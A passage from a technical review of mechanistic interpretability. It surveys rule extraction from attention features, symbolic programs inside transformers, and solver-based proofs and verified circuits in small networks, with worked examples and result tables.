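*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning of their own in OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary ones. The paper also counted zero weights as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable because a zero weight does nothing. But when nearly all the weights are zero, only the figure for nonzero weights is very informative about how understandable the model is.

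### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller rules inside an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head and tried to describe when each feature is active. Researchers usually do this by reading texts that activate the feature, but Friedman and colleagues derived rules from the head's weights.

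When "speaks" follows the name of a Canadian city, the head's query and key weights determine how strongly "speaks" attends to the city, and its value weights determine whether the city raises or lowers the feature for "English". If attention is strong, a positive effect produces a skip-gram rule, in which a city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", while a negative effect, as there might be for Montreal, produces an absence rule, which suppresses "English".

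Absence rules are easy to miss with the usual method of reading the texts that activate a feature. For the "English" feature, those texts won't include any in which Montreal suppressed it, so a reader might conclude that any Canadian city activates it. Friedman and colleagues' figures for how common such suppression is range from more than a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of features with skip-gram rules.

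When both kinds of rule apply, the outcome can depend on how many times each word appears. Suppose Vancouver contributes +1 to a feature, Montreal contributes −1.5, and a head attends equally to every mention. One mention of each gives (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, so the feature stays off. Two mentions of Vancouver and one of Montreal give (2 − 1.5)/3 ≈ 0.17, so the feature turns on. Friedman and colleagues found a few examples of such counting rules in GPT-2 small.

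About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though those in later layers were harder to describe. The test compared texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all, so it gives little evidence about weak or borderline cases. A list of 100 patterns for one feature is also much longer than the copying program, and closer to a lookup table. For heads after the first layer, the rules depend on earlier features that need their own descriptions.

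### Rules about the shape of circuits

Logical rules can also describe the structure of whole circuits. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that fit a set of examples, in this case circuits. One such rule might be that circuits for a certain task contain an early attention head that feeds a later one. The rule would not describe what the heads compute or what the model will answer.

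Aljaafari and colleagues describe the behaviour of components separately, using causal evidence and the roles of the tokens involved. These descriptions distinguished tasks in which attention copies information from tasks in which MLPs bind information. The structural rules separated types of circuit much better than standard graph comparison methods, and some carried over to models of other sizes and families. The rules could therefore help researchers decide whether two teams have found the same mechanism, but two circuits with the same structure could still carry out different programs.

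### Whether language models contain short programs

Each D-RASP program comes from a network trained on a single task. A large language model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, and a program that reproduced all its answers would have to include all of this. Huang and colleagues agree that a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program. Gao and colleagues raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do even a single complex task in ways that no simple description captures.

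Huang and colleagues reply that a language model may still contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. Their main evidence is that real language models contain induction heads, which carry out essentially the same steps as the copying program. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-step route from Dallas to Austin also fits this view. The rule capital(state(city)) is short, and a person can understand it without knowing the long list of facts about cities and states it relies on, just as they can understand a program without reading the database it uses.

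Addition is a harder case for the reply. Children learn a short program for it at school, yet several language models seem to add with many separate heuristics or lookup-table entries. So a model may not use a short program even when one exists. The D-RASP results suggest looking for sub-programs where a model handles inputs much longer than those it trained on. This is hard to check for a commercial model because outsiders seldom know what its training data contained.

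A sub-program may also do different things in different contexts. For example, two of GPT-2 small's induction heads could be described as a copying routine on repeated random text, but not on the indirect-object task.

Extracting such sub-programs would also be a much larger job than anything Huang and colleagues have tried. By their formula, the exact D-RASP program for GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, would have more than 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but researchers would probably still have to limit the search to one behaviour and a narrow set of prompts. The resulting program might describe the model only on similar prompts, the limitation of circuits that programs were supposed to overcome.

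## Proofs and solver checks of symbolic explanations

Huang and colleagues accepted a D-RASP program if it matched the transformer on at least 90% of sampled inputs. Even a stricter threshold would allow rare failures. If an explanation is wrong on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs will miss the error about 90% of the time. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

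Researchers can look for such a proof with a solver, a program that determines whether several conditions can all hold at once. They give it the set of inputs and the opposite of what they hope to prove, for instance that the network and the explanation give different answers. Any input that meets these conditions is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the explanation holds for the whole set. The solver may also run out of time before reaching either result.

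A solver can cover infinitely many inputs by dividing them into cases. Suppose the claim is that network A, which returns a + ReLU(b − a), always returns the larger input. If b is at least a, the output is a + (b − a) = b. If b is smaller, the output is a + 0 = a. Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so solvers for larger networks often calculate bounds instead. If a and b are between 0 and 1, then b − a is between −1 and 1, the ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, and the network's output is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, since the output never exceeds 1. The calculation ignores that a has the same value in both terms of the formula.

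The same two cases prove that network B returns the larger input, so this proof says nothing about how either network works. A formula read from a network's structure can preserve the difference. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two formulas for networks that compute the larger of two inputs:

b ⊕ (a ⊙ ¬b) and a ⊕ ¬(¬b ⊕ a).

In this logic, truth values run from 0 to 1, ¬x is 1 − x, x ⊕ y is the smaller of x + y and 1, and x ⊙ y is the larger of x + y − 1 and 0. The first formula equals b + ReLU(a − b), which is network B, and the second equals a + ReLU(b − a), which is network A.

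### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets almost twelve times as much attention as 48.

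The most direct proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues shortened it by proving that the model needs checking only on lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Instead of the list 20, 50, 35, 7, for example, the proof checks lists such as 20, 50, 20, 7 and 35, 50, 35, 7. This works because an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of 20 and 35 can't do more harm than the worse of the two. Even shorter proofs treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful one.

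| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of a trick that reduces the error from minimising terms separately. If y is between 0 and 10, the minimum of y + (−y) is 0. Minimising each term separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because it sets y to 0 in the first term and 10 in the second. Moving the part that varies with y from one term to the other before minimising avoids most of this gap.

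Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation", because a proof must assume that the unexplained parts of a model take the most harmful values possible. The guarantee can therefore be 70.2% even though the model's accuracy is 99.92%. The gap comes from what the explanation leaves out and any looseness in the proof. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. This makes the method useful for comparing explanations, as Wu and colleagues did with their accounts of group multiplication.

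### Why small errors add up

A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01 usually add up to about 0.1, because many of them cancel. Unless a proof can show that they must cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the matrices that determine attention. Simplifying the product of the matrices caused only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound became orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

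Depth makes this worse. If a layer can magnify earlier errors by a factor K and adds an error of up to d, then

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + d.

With K = 2 and d = 0.01, the bound after twelve layers is about 41, however small the real error is.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this recursion to outline how researchers could generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs many layers at once from one list of features. For a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, the method gave a useful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Normally the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the others raised this share to 80% but increased the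 reconstruction error by about 20%.

*BlockCert* (2025) uses a theorem checked in Lean to combine the errors for each block of a model into a total, and applies this to the language model TinyLlama. The block errors are measured, so the total is guaranteed only if those measurements are upper bounds.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations that do not have to be proofs. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones. This change could solve the problem of accumulating errors but would give up the protection against rare inputs that makes a proof attractive.

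### Circuits with guarantees

Ordinary circuit searches measure faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably stay close to the network throughout a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel. If f is the network, f_C the circuit and δ the permitted difference, they require

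‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

A solver checks the circuit and the full network together, with the same input to both, to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver proves that the outputs still cannot differ by more than δ.

A second guarantee covers patching the activations outside the circuit with any values that inputs in the region can produce, rather than with zero or an average.

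Hadad and colleagues tested the search on small image networks, using neurons as the parts for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest:

| Images | Average circuit size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that met the requirement | Average circuit size, proved search | Average time, proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
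| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the proved search met the requirement because the search rejects any that don't. The sampled circuits often failed, even though adding a few parts was usually enough to get a guarantee. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average. In the patching experiments, circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the stricter requirement only 33% to 63% of the time.

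Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Their example has six nodes, which output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network XORs all six outputs, which always gives x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
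| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Node 1 |

Removing parts one at a time can stop at nodes 1, 2 and 3, because nodes 2 and 3 cancel each other out and must be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, requiring both guarantees prevents this, and the search then finds a subset-minimal circuit. There may still be several such circuits. Node 1 alone matches this network on every input, and so do nodes 2 and 4 together, so a proof of agreement can't be used to choose between them. Tan and colleagues make the same point about provable methods in general, and add that these methods currently work only on small models.

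A circuit search may return a different circuit if a few of its examples change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guarantee of stability. Its method repeatedly deletes random examples, reruns the search, and keeps only the parts on which the runs overwhelmingly agree. If each run deletes 90% of the examples and a decision about a part needs 95% agreement, that decision will, with high statistical confidence, stay the same under any five insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. A search that always made the same mistake would also be stable, so stability doesn't show that a circuit is correct.

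### A verified quote-closing circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to verify a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation and, in a second task, between a square and a curly closing bracket. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type.

Ordinary transformers contain operations that solvers handle badly, so Somani trained a modified one. Its attention weights can be exactly zero, its MLPs are piecewise linear, and further training removed layer normalization. These changes raised the loss from 3.13 to 3.21.

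Somani first searched this model for small circuits and tested them on new prompts. One bracket circuit was perfect on the 256 prompts used to find it but got only 247 of 256 new ones right. After a search with more prompts, another got 255 of 256. The final bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. A quotation circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512. Small circuits can therefore be nearly right but not exact, and in an ordinary network an exact circuit may be too large to explain much. The contrast between the tasks also shows that a simple rule doesn't guarantee a small circuit.

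Somani then replaced two attention heads in the quotation circuit with short symbolic programs that determine where to attend. Retraining the whole model eventually made it perfect on the task, but removing both programs then changed none of its choices, so it was not relying on them. Even before retraining, the model could get 1,256 of 1,280 prompts right without those two heads, and retraining taught it to get the other 24 right without them too. So if a network still works after someone installs a program in it, that is no evidence that it uses the program.

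To prevent this, Somani froze every parameter outside the two program heads and adjusted only how those heads read and write information. One of the heads then proved unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections: from the token vectors to the first MLP, from there to the program head, and from the head to the logits. Gao and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their weight-sparse model. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 listed prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark:

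| Property | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as the symbolic rule | All 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant text doesn't change the choice | All 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Deleting a connection changes the circuit's choice on some prompt | 640 prompts for each connection |
| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual stream don't change the choice | Any change of up to 0.01 in each number |

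Somani acknowledges that equivalence could be checked by running all 1,280 prompts. Robustness covers infinitely many changes, so it needs a proof. If the right mark's logit leads by m, and the output weights for the two marks differ by a total of w, changing each number by less than m/w cannot reverse the choice. With a lead of 0.3 and a total difference of 20, the limit is 0.015, close to the smallest limit among the 1,280 prompts.

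The proof applies to the rebuilt model. It does not show that the original attention heads carried out the program, or that the original model had a circuit with three connections. The backup route also remains, so the full model can still get 1,256 prompts right without the program heads, and "necessary" means necessary within the circuit. To make a similar claim about an ordinary network, researchers would have to verify its own attention and account for any backup routes.

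A solver can also test an explanation of a model that nobody has rebuilt. Somani trained a small stand-in network to imitate a quotation circuit from Gao and colleagues' work and proposed a program to explain the circuit. The program was right on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample. Given an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit and the stand-in chose a single quotation mark, while the program chose a double one.

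### Verified programs and formulas

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use solvers to help write programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. To recognise correctly nested brackets, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It rejects the string if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones, or if the totals differ at the end.

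Jiang and colleagues' search makes small random changes to a program, favouring versions that are short and fit the examples. A checker called Kind2 then looks for a string on which the program breaks its specification, and the search adds any such string to its examples. They tested the method on 18 formal languages with a limit of 300 seconds. It found a verified program for 15 of them when given a complete specification, and succeeded on 11 when given only examples and a partial specification. Without the checker, the search's bracket program was right on 99.5% of new strings, which would have looked like success in most tests of faithfulness. None of these programs came from a trained transformer, so the proofs don't show how any transformer does these tasks.

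In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) extract formulas from small trained networks that learn rules about families and graphs. One network determines whether a person has a father. Its output was always between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for people without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for people with one. The sign determines the answer, so the network provably computes "there is a y who is the father of x" for families of any size. A second check proves that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended rule.

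Hara and Watanabe trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks. Both checks succeeded for 74 of 100 networks on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on the auxiliary ones. One verified network determines whether one point in a graph can reach another in at most six steps. It looks for a path of up to two steps followed by one of up to four, while the intended rule uses the opposite order. The proof shows that both orders give the same answer on every finite graph.

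Of the networks, 108 made no errors on validation or test data, but the checks could not settle whether 12 of these were correct. At least two of the 12 were wrong. They were supposed to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing connections, but they also required the graph to contain a point that wasn't red. Hara and Watanabe noticed this in the extracted formulas and confirmed it with graphs in which every point was red.

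These successes depended on knowing the intended rule, which the checker used to decide when to stop training and which network to keep. The extraction step doesn't need the rule, so it could in principle reveal an unknown one, but it works only for a restricted kind of network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) also restricts the network, using training to push its neurons to correspond to logical operations. If every neuron does, the resulting formula represents the network exactly. Otherwise the formula is an approximation, and the method measures how close it is.

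### The declared inputs and the names of symbols

A correct proof can still cover the wrong inputs. Somani reports a counterexample to the quotation circuit just outside the 1,280 prompts. Hadad and colleagues use regions that contain small changes to each pixel, but seeing a traffic sign from another angle changes many pixels by a large amount. Enlarging the set of inputs makes the proof harder and may add some that never occur in practice.

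The proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one in use. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a network with the wrong attention mask can still be certified, but the certificate won't apply to the intended computation. It reduces this risk by using one description of the network for both running and verifying it. Rounding can also cause a mismatch, since the proofs by Somani and by Hara and Watanabe assume exact arithmetic.

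A solver also cannot check what the symbols mean. The proof about fathers would still be valid if the data recorded each employee's manager and someone had mislabelled the relation "father". People supply that relation and can check the data. A language model's features are harder to check because researchers name them after training.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such features in five families of language models. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen matched that topic, but after a small change of wording the strongest features were about workplace culture. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change about half of a sparse autoencoder's 20 strongest features in an average layer.

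They then used a solver to calculate an upper limit on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could differ from the real activations when words were replaced with synonyms. They did this one layer at a time because such solvers can't yet handle the whole model. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%, but the solver could guarantee a place among the strongest features for only two or three of the original top 20. Some of the changes in which features are strongest may be faithful to the model, which itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. The limit applies to the numbers in the reconstruction, so renaming every feature wouldn't change it.
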